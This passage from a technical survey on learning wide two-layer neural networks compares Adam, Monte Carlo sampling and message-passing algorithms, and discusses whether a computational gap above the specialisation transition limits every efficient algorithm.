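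A test with wider students seems to support this. It used the same settings as the averaging test with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and a ReLU teacher of width 100. Students with more hidden neurons than the teacher had lower plateaus, which followed the (s + 1)/s rule, where s is the student's width divided by the teacher's. A student with 500 neurons matched the average of five posterior samples, at 1.2 times the universal error. The group interprets this to mean that Adam finds five sets of weights, each like a separate sample, and that the readouts average them.

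The same pattern could arise without any sampling. Suppose that every student learns the quadratic part as well as GAMP-RIE does. A student that is s times as wide spreads this part over s times as many neurons, each with a smaller output. The student's own higher-degree terms then partly average out, and their variance falls from H to H/s. The total error is

universal error + H/s

In this experiment the universal error is about 0.015, of which H makes up three quarters, so the two explanations make similar predictions:

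| Width of the student | Adam samples the posterior | Adam learns the best quadratic part |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.026 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

For the earlier ReLU run with Δ = 0.0001, the predictions differ by only 4%, so the plateau heights are weak evidence for sampling. A better test would train two students of width 100 on the same data from different starts and compare their outputs. If Adam samples, their mean squared difference should be about 0.030, the same as between student and teacher. If both students find the same quadratic part, the difference should be about 2H, or 0.023.

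The sampling interpretation clearly fails for tanh(2z), where Adam plateaus at half the error of a single sample from the metastable state. It also failed in an earlier experiment on a tanh(2z) teacher with d = 150, Δ = 0.1 and equal readouts. Barbier and colleagues found that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reached the specialised solution from random starts at this small size, while Adam did clearly worse than a posterior sample, even though they used its lowest test error at any point during training.

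Widening a ReLU student is a practical way to bring it close to the universal error with ordinary training. It does not bring the student to the specialised solution, because averaging removes only the error from the student's own unrelated terms.

### How long Adam stays on the plateau

To measure the escape time, Barbier and colleagues trained ReLU students at several input dimensions, with γ = 0.5, α = 5 and Δ = 0.0001. They fixed the readouts at the teacher's values and counted the updates until the test error fell below each of three thresholds. All three were below the universal error of 0.01217, so a student could cross them only by specialising. For each dimension, they tried many batch sizes and kept the one that needed the fewest updates.

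As with the Monte Carlo chains, they fitted an exponential and a power law in d to the times. For equal readouts, the results were:

| Threshold | χ² of the exponential fit | χ² of the power-law fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 5.6 | 32.3 |
| 0.010 | 9.0 | 26.5 |
| 0.012 | 21.1 | 61.1 |

The exponential law fits Adam's escape times better at every threshold, by a wider margin than for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. But its χ² is also higher than the 1.1 to 2.2 found for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so it may describe the growth of Adam's escape times only roughly. As before, the three thresholds are not independent tests.

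Students that crossed the thresholds came close to the specialised error. With fixed readouts and a learning rate of 0.05, this took between 10,000 and 100,000 updates. Barbier and colleagues report that trainable readouts increased the number of updates at least tenfold, although the final error could be lower. Part of this increase may come from the lower learning rate of 0.01 used in those runs.

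All these experiments reuse a fixed data set of order d² samples. The picture changes if the student gets a new sample at every step, as in online stochastic gradient descent. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) finds that the specialisation time is then polynomial in d. Up to logarithmic factors, the student needs about

k · d^{r−1}

samples. The exponent r depends on the activation and is at least 3 once the linear and quadratic parts no longer contribute to the loss. A single neuron would need only d^{r−1} samples. The extra factor k arises because each student neuron has to find one teacher neuron among k unresolved ones, using only their combined output.

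Learning the quadratic part first shortens the process because it removes some of the noise, which allows a larger learning rate. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* calls this "quadratic shielding" and finds that it does not change the dependence on d. The simulations include networks with up to 560 inputs and 560 hidden neurons.

This is consistent with the exponential escape times because the student uses far more data. With r = 3 and k proportional to d, it uses on the order of d³ samples. For d = 200 and k = 100, k·d² is four million, while α = 5 corresponds to 200,000 samples. The apparent hardness therefore applies to learners with only on the order of d² samples.

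### The methods compared

The table below covers teachers with equal readouts and an activation that has terms above degree two. The Monte Carlo errors are for an average over many samples, and the Adam errors are for a single student with the teacher's width.

| Samples | Bayes-optimal | GAMP-RIE | Monte Carlo from a random start | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n proportional to d | learns only the linear part | optimal, through its ridge regression step | optimal in a test with ReLU | not tested; gradient descent stayed above the optimum for tanh |
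| n = αd², α below α_sp | universal error | universal error | universal error for Gaussian weights; can freeze above it for ±1 weights and low noise | about twice the universal error for ReLU |
| n = αd², α above α_sp | specialised error | universal error, never below H | near the universal error for a time that seems to grow exponentially with d; ±1 weights can freeze above it | plateau at twice the universal error for ReLU and near it for tanh(2z), for a time that seems to grow exponentially with d |
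| n much larger than d² | tends to zero | tends to H | estimated barrier becomes negligible once n is of order d^{5/2} | not tested; online gradient descent specialises after about k·d^{r−1} samples |

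## Neurons of unequal importance

The clearest signs of a computational gap come from teachers with equal readouts, where no neuron is easier to find than any other. If the readouts differ, a student can find the strong neurons first, and each one it finds makes the next easier to find. The hardness then seems confined to the weakest neurons that the data can still determine, at least in networks small enough to test.

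### The readout as signal strength

A neuron with readout vᵢ adds (vᵢ/√k)·σ(zᵢ) to the label, so doubling the readout quadruples the variance that the neuron contributes. Write pᵢ = vᵢ²/k for the neuron's share. The shares add up to one, and the sign of the readout does not matter. Everything in the label that the student cannot yet predict acts as noise on this neuron, which gives it the signal-to-noise ratio

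SNRᵢ = (n/d)·pᵢ/(Δ + error)

With equal readouts every share is 1/k, and this is the ratio α/(γ(Δ + error)) used earlier.

For activations without a quadratic part, Nguyen and Barbier argue that the data determine neuron i exactly when SNRᵢ exceeds a threshold set by the activation:

threshold = minimum over q of [−q − ln(1 − q)]/G(q)

Here G(q) is again the gain in accuracy from an overlap q, and the numerator is the penalty for that overlap. For tanh(2z), a neuron's overlap jumps from zero to about 0.75 when the neuron crosses the threshold of about 19. The neurons remain coupled through the total error.

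### Two transitions, or a continuum

Barbier and colleagues studied readouts that take the values ±1.34 and ±0.45 equally often. The squares are 1.8 and 0.2, so the strong half of the neurons carries 90 per cent of the variance and has nine times the signal-to-noise ratio of the weak half. For tanh(2z) with γ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, their formula predicts that the strong neurons specialise at α ≈ 1.0, compared with 1.76 for equal readouts. The error drops from 0.103 to about 0.06.

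The weak neurons are learned later, near α = 5. They would need nine times as much data as the strong ones if the noise stayed the same, but learning the strong neurons has already removed much of the noise. This later transition lowers the error by at most 0.01. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs at d = 200 that started at the teacher reproduced the overlaps of both groups.

With Gaussian readouts, the two steps become a continuum. In an infinitely large network some readouts are arbitrarily strong, so specialisation starts at arbitrarily small α. With k = 100, the strongest readout is about 2.5, and by the threshold formula specialisation starts near α = 0.3. With more data, the student also learns neurons with weaker readouts. At α = 2.5, solving the equations for tanh(2z) gives a cut-off of |v| ≈ 0.7. The half of the neurons below it remain unknown, but they carry only 7 per cent of the variance,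 and the error is about 0.02. With equal readouts, the error at the same sample rate is 0.03, even though the optimal student has a high overlap with every neuron.

### Signs that the hardness weakens

For Gaussian readouts, Barbier and colleagues found that the solution with the lowest error always has the most posterior mass. With equal readouts, there is a range of α in which a better solution exists but a worse one has more mass. They take this difference as a sign that learning is easier with Gaussian readouts. On its own this is weak evidence, because an algorithm can get stuck at a worse solution whichever solution has the most mass, and without a quadratic part zero overlap remains a local maximum for each neuron.

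The height of the barrier is more informative. In the estimate used earlier for Monte Carlo chains, the dip that a chain must cross to find a single neuron is roughly proportional to the inverse square of that neuron's signal-to-noise ratio, and therefore to the inverse fourth power of its readout. At α = 2.5 and Δ = 0.1, the dip for tanh(2z) with equal readouts is 0.0069 per input dimension. With Gaussian readouts and k = 100, the strongest neuron starts with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 150 and a dip of 0.0001 per input dimension, which would hardly slow a chain for d below 10,000. Finding that neuron lowers the error and raises the signal-to-noise ratio for the others.

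For a neuron just above the learnability threshold, the dip remains about 0.015 per input dimension, however well the student knows the rest of the network. Barely learnable neurons should therefore stay hard to find in large networks. With Gaussian readouts, these neurons carry little of the variance, so missing them would hardly affect the test error.

Experiments have not settled whether learning is hard with Gaussian readouts. An exponential and a power law fitted the escape times of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo about equally well, and Barbier and colleagues call their tests of hardness "inconclusive" and ask for larger ones. Unequal readouts alone are not enough to make learning easy. The ReLU teacher on which their chains stayed at the universal error for a long time had the four-valued readouts. Its strong neurons are all equally strong, and each contributes less than twice the average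 variance, so none of them is easy to learn first.

### The number of learnable neurons

When some neurons are much stronger than others, Nguyen and Barbier count the neurons above the threshold and call this number, k_c, the effective width of the teacher. It determines how the optimal error falls as the number of samples grows.

Each learned neuron has d weights, and estimating them from n noisy samples leaves an error of about (Δ + error)·d/n. For tanh(2z) the exact factor in front lies between 1 and 1.4. Each neuron below the threshold leaves its whole non-linear part in the error, which is H times its share. Adding these up gives

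error = order of k_c·d/n + order of the total share of the neurons beyond k_c

Suppose that the readouts follow a power law, vᵢ ∝ i^(−b) with b > ½, so that a few strong neurons carry most of the variance. The ratio SNRᵢ is then proportional to (n/d)·i^(−2b), and setting it equal to the threshold gives

k_c ∝ (n/d)^(1/(2b))

until all k neurons are learnable. At the cut-off a neuron's share is of order d/n, and for b > ½ the neurons beyond it have a total share of order k_c·d/n as well. Both terms are then of the same order, and the optimal error is simply of order k_c·d/n. This single law contains two regimes:

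- While n is much smaller than k^(2b)·d, new neurons keep becoming learnable and the error falls as n^(1/(2b) − 1).
- Once n is much larger than that, the student only refines neurons it already knows, and the error falls as 1/n.

For b = 1 the exponents are −1/2 and −1. The slower rate comes from the growing number of weights the student must estimate.

Nguyen and Barbier trained students on a tanh(2z) teacher with d = 200, k = 100, Δ = 0.01 and b = 1. Solving their equations for this teacher gives:

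| Samples per hidden weight | Learnable neurons | Optimal error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 21 | 0.004 |
| 8 | 47 | 0.0014 |
| 32 | 99 | 0.0004 |

The universal error is 0.103 in every row. At two samples per weight, learning a fifth of the neurons removes 96 per cent of it. The error in the table falls faster than n^(−1/2) even before all neurons are learnable, partly because the power law stops at neuron 100, so its tail is shorter than in the asymptotic formula.

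The effect of this hierarchy at n = αd² depends on how steeply the readouts decay. For equal or Gaussian readouts, the optimal error does not vanish as d grows. For power laws with b > ½, it vanishes as d^(1/(2b) − 1). If the readouts decay exponentially, only about ln d neurons are learnable and the error is of order (ln d)/d.

These results rest on the same heuristic derivation as before. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs agreed with the predicted overlaps for uniformly distributed, power-law and exponentially decaying readouts. The runs started with the first k_c student neurons at the teacher's values and the others at random, so they confirm the overlaps and errors, but only the theory supports the value of k_c. It is also unclear how well a power law describes real tasks. Nguyen and Barbier point to the spectrum of natural images and to word frequencies, but concede that neither measures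 the importance of features directly.

### What Adam learns

The students in these experiments had trainable readouts and between 10 and 100 hidden neurons. Nguyen and Barbier trained them with Adam for 10,000 passes over the data, rescaled each neuron's weight vector to unit length after every pass, and averaged the results over nine runs.

At two samples per weight, a narrower student beat one with the teacher's full width. For ReLU teachers with equal readouts, by contrast, extra neurons had lowered the error by averaging out the student's own unrelated terms. With power-law readouts the student finds the strong neurons, and Nguyen and Barbier attribute the harm to surplus neurons that fit directions the data cannot determine. In their theory, the teacher's neurons beyond k_c are indistinguishable from label noise, so a student of width k_c loses nothing by ignoring them. Below the best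 width, the error fell with the student's width kₛ roughly as kₛ^(1 − 2b), which is the share contributed by the neurons that a student of that size has to leave out.

Students with width near k_c followed both predicted exponents as the number of samples grew, for b = 1 and b = 1.2. Adam therefore gets well below the universal error here, whereas it stayed at that error for a long time on teachers with equal readouts.

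A small gap remained. With many samples, the weakest 5 per cent or so of the neurons stayed unlearned, and the error fell more slowly than 1/n. For b = 1, the five weakest neurons account for only 0.03 per cent of the variance, which leaves an error of about 0.00003. That is a tenth of the optimal error at 32 samples per weight, but equal to the optimal error at about 300. A few unlearned neurons can therefore slow the fall in error when data are plentiful.

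The cause of the gap is unsettled. Nguyen and Barbier suggest it could be a computational barrier or their training procedure, but their experiments do not distinguish between them. They conjecture that Adam learns a neuron once its signal-to-noise ratio exceeds a threshold somewhat higher than the optimal one. If the two thresholds differ by a constant factor, the exponents are the same and only the constant in front differs.

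There is reason to doubt that the factor stays constant as d grows. Nguyen and Barbier note that, for a cubic activation and strong noise, finding one neuron is equivalent to finding a hidden vector in a noisy three-way array, a problem with a known computational-statistical gap. The barrier estimate also suggests that the factor changes with d, because the dip per input dimension must fall to about 1/d before it stops mattering, which requires a ratio of order √d. For tanh(2z), this ratio is about 22 at d = 200, barely above the optimal threshold of 19, but about 150 at d = 10,000. If Adam faces a similar barrier, the exponents in n could still hold at any fixed d, while the distance from the optimum would grow with d. The estimate is rough, and it failed to explain the long plateaus of equal-readout teachers at d = 200. Still, the good results at d = 200 are weak evidence about large networks.

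### A gap in the exponent

For networks of fixed width, theory predicts that the gap can change the exponent itself. In *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models*, Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) study labels that are sums of functions of a fixed number of orthogonal directions, again with strengths proportional to i^(−b). They first let n and d go to infinity in proportion, then consider many directions and many samples.

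If the functions are even and have a quadratic part, there is no gap in the rates. Defilippis and colleagues prove that the i-th direction becomes detectable when n/d is of order i^(2b). They also prove that a spectral estimator reaches the optimal rates without prior knowledge of the functions or of how fast their strengths decay. For b > ½, the error exponent before saturation is 1/(2b) − 1, as in Nguyen and Barbier's theory, although the widths and activations differ.

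If the noise sensitivity exponent β⋆ is larger than one, AMP finds the weaker directions much later. Its threshold for a weak neuron grows as the inverse signal-to-noise ratio per sample raised to the power β⋆, and that ratio falls as i^(−2b). According to Defilippis and colleagues, the i-th direction then requires

n/d of order i^(2bβ⋆)

The number of directions that AMP has found grows only as (n/d)^(1/(2bβ⋆)), and the directions it has not found leave an error proportional to

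(n/d)^((1/(2b) − 1)/β⋆)

So β⋆ divides the exponent. For b = 1 and β⋆ = 2, the error of AMP falls as n^(−1/4), while the optimal error should still fall as n^(−1/2). Halving the error then takes sixteen times as much data with AMP, instead of four times as much at the optimal rate. The optimal rate for β⋆ > 1 is expected but not proved, which is why Defilippis and colleagues call the gaps in the rates only "possible".

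Tanh has β⋆ = 2, yet the Adam students followed the exponent −1/2. This does not contradict the AMP theory, in which d goes to infinity first, so that a random start has vanishing overlap with the teacher neurons and the barriers cannot be crossed. At d = 200, a random weight vector has an overlap of about 0.07 with any given teacher neuron, and the estimated barrier at the threshold reduces the posterior mass by a factor of only about 20. The theory also concerns a different algorithm and mainly even functions. Measuring Adam's exponent at several much larger values of d would show whether it moves away from the optimal exponent.

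### Two hidden layers

A second hidden layer creates unequal readouts even when the teacher's own readouts are equal. The linear part of the outer activation passes the first layer's outputs on to the label, so each first-layer neuron has an effective readout. This is a sum over the neuron's random connections to the second layer, and is therefore nearly Gaussian. Barbier and colleagues tested this with a tanh(2z) teacher scaled to unit variance, with both widths equal to d/2, α = 4, Δ = 0.2 and equal readouts. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo from random starts settled at an error of 0.2, the error predicted by the theory for a metastable state where the first layer has specialised and the second has not. The chains reached full specialisation only in a small network with d = 50. Adam, which they tested with almost no label noise, missed the partly specialised state and stopped at the universal solution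 as d grew, and they do not know why. The linear part appears to matter, because Nguyen and Barbier predict that neither layer can be learned without the other when the activation lacks both a linear and a quadratic part. Both layers then specialise in one jump, once n is of order d times the width of the first layer, whatever the readouts.

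## Is the gap a limit on every efficient algorithm?

On wide teachers with equal readouts, the fast algorithms that researchers have tried stall near the universal solution. The argument for a general limit is that these algorithms represent a much larger class, and that no polynomial-time algorithm can do what that class cannot. Most of the theorems behind these two claims concern narrower networks or smaller samples. For one kind of wide teacher, however, the gap follows from a hardness assumption about a much-studied problem.

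### What the failed runs cover

By construction, GAMP-RIE cannot specialise, so its failure to specialise is not evidence of hardness. The evidence comes from Monte Carlo sampling and Adam, whose escape times seem to grow exponentially with d when the readouts are equal. Both move through the weights in small steps, guided mainly by how well the weights fit the labels.

A barrier to local search may disappear if the algorithm optimises a different function. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, give the example of planted clique, where the task is to find a hidden group of mutually connected nodes in a random graph. A barrier in the likelihood stops local search even in the range where the problem is easy, but a modified cost function is easy to optimise there and leads to a good estimate. So a barrier in the posterior of a wide network rules out local search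 on that posterior, but not other algorithms.

### First-order methods

Celentano and colleagues (2020) and Montanari and Wu (2024) proved that AMP, with the right functions in its steps, is at least as accurate as any other first-order method. A first-order method uses the inputs only by multiplying the input matrix or its transpose by vectors it has already computed, and it may apply any function between these multiplications. Gradient descent on the full data set is a first-order method because it multiplies the inputs by the weights to get the outputs, then multiplies the residuals by the inputs to get the gradient. Troiani and colleagues use the theorem to show that AMP's thresholds are limits for all first-order methods, including gradient descent on neural networks.

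The theorem does not directly apply to the wide network. It requires the numbers of hidden neurons and passes to stay fixed as d grows, and the number of samples to be proportional to d. In the wide network, the number of neurons grows with d and the number of samples with d². The Adam students that escaped needed between 10,000 and 100,000 updates.

It is also unclear whether AMP's exact thresholds apply to algorithms outside the first-order class. Maleki and colleagues discuss finding a hidden vector in a noisy matrix, where the possible gap is only a constant factor in the signal strength. Most experts believe that AMP has the best threshold among efficient methods, but existing proofs rule out only polynomials of constant degree in the data. Strong evidence would require ruling out polynomials whose degree grows like log d. There is better evidence for gaps in how fast the required sample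 size grows with d, and the gap in wide networks seems to be of this kind.

### Exponents that moved with the algorithm

Several barriers to learning a single neuron limit only particular algorithms, although they once looked fundamental. For a label y = g(z), the information exponent is the lowest degree ℓ ≥ 1 at which g has a non-zero Hermite coefficient. It is 1 for tanh, 2 for |z| and 3 for z³ − 3z. A random start overlaps with the teacher by about 1/√d, and the useful part of the gradient is proportional to that overlap to the power ℓ − 1. For ℓ above 2, online gradient descent therefore needs about d^(ℓ−1) samples, up to logarithmic factors.

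Query models give bounds for larger classes of algorithms. A statistical-query algorithm queries averages of functions of x and y, without access to individual examples, and an adversary may change each answer by about as much as random sampling would. In the correlational version, only averages of y multiplied by a function of x are allowed. Correlational algorithms need about d^(ℓ/2) samples to learn a single neuron with ℓ ≥ 2. For z³ − 3z, this is d^(3/2), compared with d² for online gradient descent.

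Yet a simple method, averaging the inputs with labels above 2, learns this neuron from a number of samples proportional to d. The label z³ − 3z exceeds 2 only when z exceeds 2, which happens in about 2.3 per cent of examples, so this average points towards the teacher's weights. A linear fit would fail because the average of y·z is zero. The correlational bound does not apply to the averaging method because it uses a non-linear function of the label.

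The generative exponent accounts for such methods. It is the smallest information exponent obtainable by first applying a function to the labels. For z³ − 3z it is 1, and for every polynomial it is at most 2.

Gradient descent can transform labels implicitly. If a student takes two steps on the same example, the first step changes its output on that example by an amount that depends on the label y, so the gradient in the second step contains powers of y such as y². Dandi and colleagues showed in 2024 that gradient descent on a reused batch can find, within a few steps, directions that online gradient descent needs far more data to find.

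Functions with a generative exponent above 2 remain hard for query algorithms. The query bound grows as d to half the generative exponent, so it is d² for z²·exp(−z²), whose generative exponent is 4. Networks trained by gradient-based methods had not reached the query bound for exponents of 3 or more until *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proved that a specially designed training procedure does so for every exponent, up to logarithmic factors. The procedure trains a network with one hidden layer and combines transformed labels with random perturbations of the weights, which raise the signal in the gradient relative to the noise. Ordinary online training would need about d³ samples for z²·exp(−z²). In the paper's experiments, the required number of samples grew roughly as d², as the theory predicts.

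Given these results, the failure of one training method is weaker evidence that the gap limits every efficient algorithm. The results also limit what one can infer from the k·d^(r−1) samples that a wide student needs in online training. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* assumes a fresh sample at every step and leaves open how fast a student specialises if it reuses its data.

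### Why the same tricks help less with many neurons

In a wide network, the label is a sum over many neurons and is nearly Gaussian, so a large label gives very little information about any particular neuron. Selecting examples by their labels therefore no longer works well. Having to rely on squared labels increases the number of samples AMP needs by a further factor of k, as the exponent β⋆ describes. With a cubic teacher, relying on squared labels would require n of order k²d, which is d³ when k is proportional to d.

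The best-known query bounds for networks with one hidden layer do not settle whether the gap limits every efficient algorithm. Goel et al. and Diakonikolas et al. proved in 2020 that, for some ReLU networks whose width grows with d, correlational algorithms need a number of samples that grows faster than any power of d. Troiani et al. point out that these are worst-case bounds. The proofs choose the weights and readouts so that the informative low-degree parts of the function cancel, which does not happen in a network with random weights and equal readouts.

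Oko, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Learning sum of diverse features*, study a closer model, a sum of k neurons with nearly orthogonal weight vectors, where each neuron applies its own unknown polynomial with information exponent p above 2. They prove that a two-stage procedure learns the sum from about k·d^(p−1) samples. The first stage trains the hidden weights by online gradient descent while ignoring interactions between student neurons, and the second fits the readouts. For activations with linear or quadratic parts, they suggest fitting those parts first and subtracting them from the labels.

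Oko and colleagues also derive a correlational query bound that corresponds to about k·d^(p/2) samples. For algorithms that may transform the labels, they prove a bound of the form (kd)^ρ, where ρ can be made arbitrarily large by choosing suitable polynomials. When the number of neurons is fixed, query algorithms can learn polynomials from a number of samples proportional to d, but with many neurons, transforming the labels no longer guarantees this.

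For random weight vectors, their assumptions allow k to grow only up to about √d. If we extend their formulas beyond that range to k proportional to d, they give the following sample sizes for d = 200 and k = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. The relevant degree is the lowest degree above two that appears in the activation, since the linear and quadratic parts are easy to learn.

| | Degree 3 (tanh, ELU) | Degree 4 (ReLU) | Basis for wide networks |
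|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal learner | kd = 20,000 | kd = 20,000 | heuristic theory |
| Correlational query bound | k·d^(3/2) ≈ 280,000 | k·d² = 4 million | extrapolation from k below √d |
| Online gradient descent | k·d² = 4 million | k·d³ = 800 million | heuristic theory and simulations |

With k proportional to d, the query bound for degree 3 is of order d^(5/2), which is only √d times larger than d². At d = 200 this factor is about 14, so constants matter a lot. The experiments at α = 5 used 200,000 samples, close to the 280,000 in the table. A tanh student that escapes at this size is therefore weak evidence against a gap in large networks.

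### A link to a well-studied problem

Tensor decomposition recovers individual neurons from the cubic part of the teacher's function. The method multiplies each label by the three-way array of cubic Hermite polynomials of the input and averages over the data. In expectation, this average is a sum of k rank-one arrays, one for each teacher neuron. Unlike the matrix in the quadratic part, this sum generally changes when rotating the neurons among themselves, so it identifies them.

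The difficulty is noise in the average. With n samples, each entry has an error of order 1/√n, while one neuron contributes an array of total size 1/√k. Nguyen and Barbier note that finding one cubic neuron under heavy noise is information-theoretically equivalent to tensor PCA, the problem of finding a hidden vector in a noisy three-way array. The data determine the vector once the squared signal-to-noise ratio of the array is of order d, but the known efficient algorithms need it to be of order d^(3/2). For a neuron in the network, this squared ratio is of order n/k, so the conditions become n of order kd and n of order k·d^(3/2), which match the first two rows of the table.

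Two frameworks support the belief that tensor PCA is hard between these limits. The low-degree framework covers estimators that are polynomials in the data of degree about log d. Hopkins conjectured that these are as powerful as all polynomial-time algorithms for many natural statistical problems. The sum-of-squares hierarchy is a family of convex relaxations that covers many spectral and message-passing methods. Maleki and colleagues regard the failure of its low levels as compelling evidence of a computational barrier, and they list tensor PCA among the problems where researchers have proved this failure.

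One can connect the wide network to this problem by a simple construction. Suppose someone provides data from a single cubic neuron, with labels

y = σ(z)/√k + noise of variance Δ, where σ(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6

Suppose we draw k − 1 further neurons at random, compute their outputs on the same inputs, divide these outputs by √k and add them to the labels. The result is exactly a data set from a wide cubic teacher with equal readouts. If a fast learner could align its neurons with most of this teacher's neurons, it would probably find the original neuron too, since nothing distinguishes that neuron from the rest. We could then identify it by comparing the learner's neurons with the k − 1 known ones.

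A fast specialising algorithm for the wide cubic teacher would therefore solve the noisy one-neuron problem. For example, with d = 10,000, k = 5,000, α = 2 and Δ = 1.25, the quantity n/(kΔ), which plays the role of the squared signal-to-noise ratio, is 32,000. By Nguyen and Barbier's threshold formula, the data determine the neuron once this quantity exceeds about 1.46d, or 14,600. However, the known efficient methods require it to be of order d^(3/2), or one million. Squaring the labels requires even more data.

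This argument covers every polynomial-time algorithm, but it assumes that the noisy one-neuron problem is hard. The equivalence with tensor PCA is information-theoretic, so hardness for efficient algorithms may not carry over. The argument also requires a fixed amount of label noise. If Δ falls below order 1/√d, known methods can find the single neuron, and the construction no longer implies anything about the network.

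The construction does not work for ReLU or tanh either. Because both have a linear part, linear regression can easily find a neuron on its own, but in the full network it recovers only the sum of all neurons. For these activations, the case for a general limit depends on the analogy with the cubic teacher and on the failed experiments.

### Algorithms that escape the usual bounds

A proof that a large class of algorithms is slow does not rule out a fast algorithm outside that class. The standard example is learning a parity, where each input is a string of d random bits and the label is the sum, modulo 2, of an unknown subset of them. Different subsets give uncorrelated labels, so each average that a query algorithm requests can exclude only a few of the 2^d possibilities, and the algorithm needs exponentially many queries. But each labeled input also gives a linear equation modulo 2, and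 slightly more than d equations usually determine the subset. Gaussian elimination solves them in about d³ operations.

A little noise defeats this method. Suppose that 10 per cent of the labels are wrong and d = 100. Elimination adds up about 50 equations to find each unknown bit, and the sum is correct with a probability of only

½ + ½·(0.8)^50 ≈ 0.500007

The best known algorithms for noisy parities take nearly exponential time.

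Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021) found a similar exception for a single neuron whose activation is a rapidly oscillating cosine. Gradient-based methods fail to learn this neuron. Without noise, however, each label determines the neuron's input up to a sign and an unknown whole number of periods. Combining d + 1 examples gives an equation with integer unknowns. Lattice reduction, an algorithm for finding short integer vectors, solves this equation in polynomial time.

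The method works only if the noise is exponentially small in d, because the equation can involve very large integers that amplify any error. Song, Zadik and Bruna also proved that a fast algorithm that tolerates ordinary noise would give a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems cryptographers believe to be hard. Lattice reduction also closes the gap in noise-free phase retrieval.

Neither exception seems to threaten the gap in wide networks with noisy labels. Both methods rely on exact equations, and the experiments used noise that does not shrink with d. Even Δ = 0.0001 is far larger than exp(−200), which is about 10^(−87). The gap is less certain for noiseless labels, because hardness results for gradient descent or query algorithms do not rule out an algebraic shortcut.

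Tensor PCA is an exception even with noise. For a hidden vector in a symmetric four-way array, polynomial-time statistical-query algorithms need at least about d³ samples, according to Maleki and colleagues, while spectral methods succeed with about d². Query bounds can therefore overstate a gap, because they apply to algorithms that must tolerate adversarial errors that real data do not contain. The low-degree framework is correct here and has a better record overall, but it also misses some fast algorithms that correspond to high-degree polynomials with a special structure.

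### Is GAMP-RIE the best fast predictor?

In January 2025, Barbier and colleagues asked whether any polynomial-time learner can predict better than GAMP-RIE when n is proportional to d². Their theory implies that none can below the specialisation transition, because GAMP-RIE reaches the Bayes-optimal error there. Maillard and colleagues note that the best algorithm for measurements with an arbitrary structure is unknown, but this argument does not need a general theorem about message passing.

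Above the transition, the answer depends on the readouts. For power-law readouts with exponent b > ½, GAMP-RIE is very probably not the best efficient algorithm. The strongest neuron carries a fixed share of the variance, about 61 per cent for b = 1, so the noise does not grow with d relative to its signal. If the activation has a cubic part, tensor methods should find this neuron with about d^(3/2) samples, far fewer than d². An algorithm that finds the strongest neurons and subtracts their outputs would then predict better than any quadratic function, as Adam already does in the experiments at d = 200.

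With Gaussian readouts, however, even the strongest neuron should be hard to find in very large networks. By the same estimate, a neuron becomes easy to find once its squared readout is of order √d, but the largest of k squared Gaussian readouts grows only like 2 ln k. At d = 200, √d is about 14 and the largest squared readout is about 6, so these values are too close for experiments to show what happens in large networks. This may explain why the existing tests with Gaussian readouts were inconclusive.

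With equal readouts, it is not known whether an efficient algorithm can beat GAMP-RIE, but the evidence suggests that none can. For the cubic teacher, GAMP-RIE predicts only a constant, and the construction above suggests that no efficient algorithm can align its neurons with the teacher's when the labels are noisy. For ReLU and tanh, nobody has found an efficient algorithm that does better in large networks, or proved that none exists.

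### Why wide ReLU networks stall although β⋆ = 1

The theory of Defilippis and colleagues for narrow networks seems to contradict the hardness of ReLU. Since ReLU has β⋆ = 1, the theory implies that AMP specialises once n exceeds about 0.57kd, but wide ReLU students stall at the universal error even with ten samples per hidden weight.

By Afanah and Rosenow's formula, noise of 0.1 raises the threshold only to about 1.2 samples per weight, so constants do not explain the difference. The experiments used Adam and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo instead of AMP, so AMP might still succeed where those algorithms fail. The theory also takes d to infinity before k, whereas in the wide network both grow together.

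The formulas suggest that this order of limits is decisive, because the threshold of 0.57 seems to mark the point where a student starts to learn the quadratic part. In the universal solution for a narrow teacher, learning of the quadratic part begins at

n/(kd) = (Δ + H + μ₂²/2)/μ₂²

where H is again the variance of the higher-degree parts. For ReLU this equals 0.57 + 2πΔ, which is exactly Afanah and Rosenow's specialisation threshold with Δ in place of the temperature T. A purely quadratic activation confirms the connection. For this activation, the narrow theory predicts specialisation at half a sample per weight, although no amount of data can identify the neurons of such a teacher.

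The narrow theory also uses specialisation in a weaker sense. There, a student counts as specialised even if it has recovered the teacher's weights only up to a rotation and its neurons are not aligned with individual teacher neurons. The wide ReLU students reach this stage quickly and stall only afterwards, when they need to find the right rotation.

In a narrow network, the right rotation should be much easier to find. Once the student has learned the k-dimensional space that the teacher's weights span, the other d − k input directions are irrelevant. The tensor estimate for ReLU then requires about k·k² samples instead of k·d². If k is fixed and d grows, any sample size proportional to kd eventually exceeds k³, so AMP faces no further obstacle of this kind. If k is proportional to d, the remaining problem is about as large as the original. With k = 100 and d = 200, ten samples per weight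 is 200,000 in total, while k³ is one million, and the shortfall grows with d.

This explanation is inferred from the formulas, and no experiment has tested it. If it is right, a ReLU student with ten samples per weight should stall only when k is large compared with √d. Training students of different widths at the same large d, each with a teacher of equal width, would show whether the plateau disappears for narrow networks.
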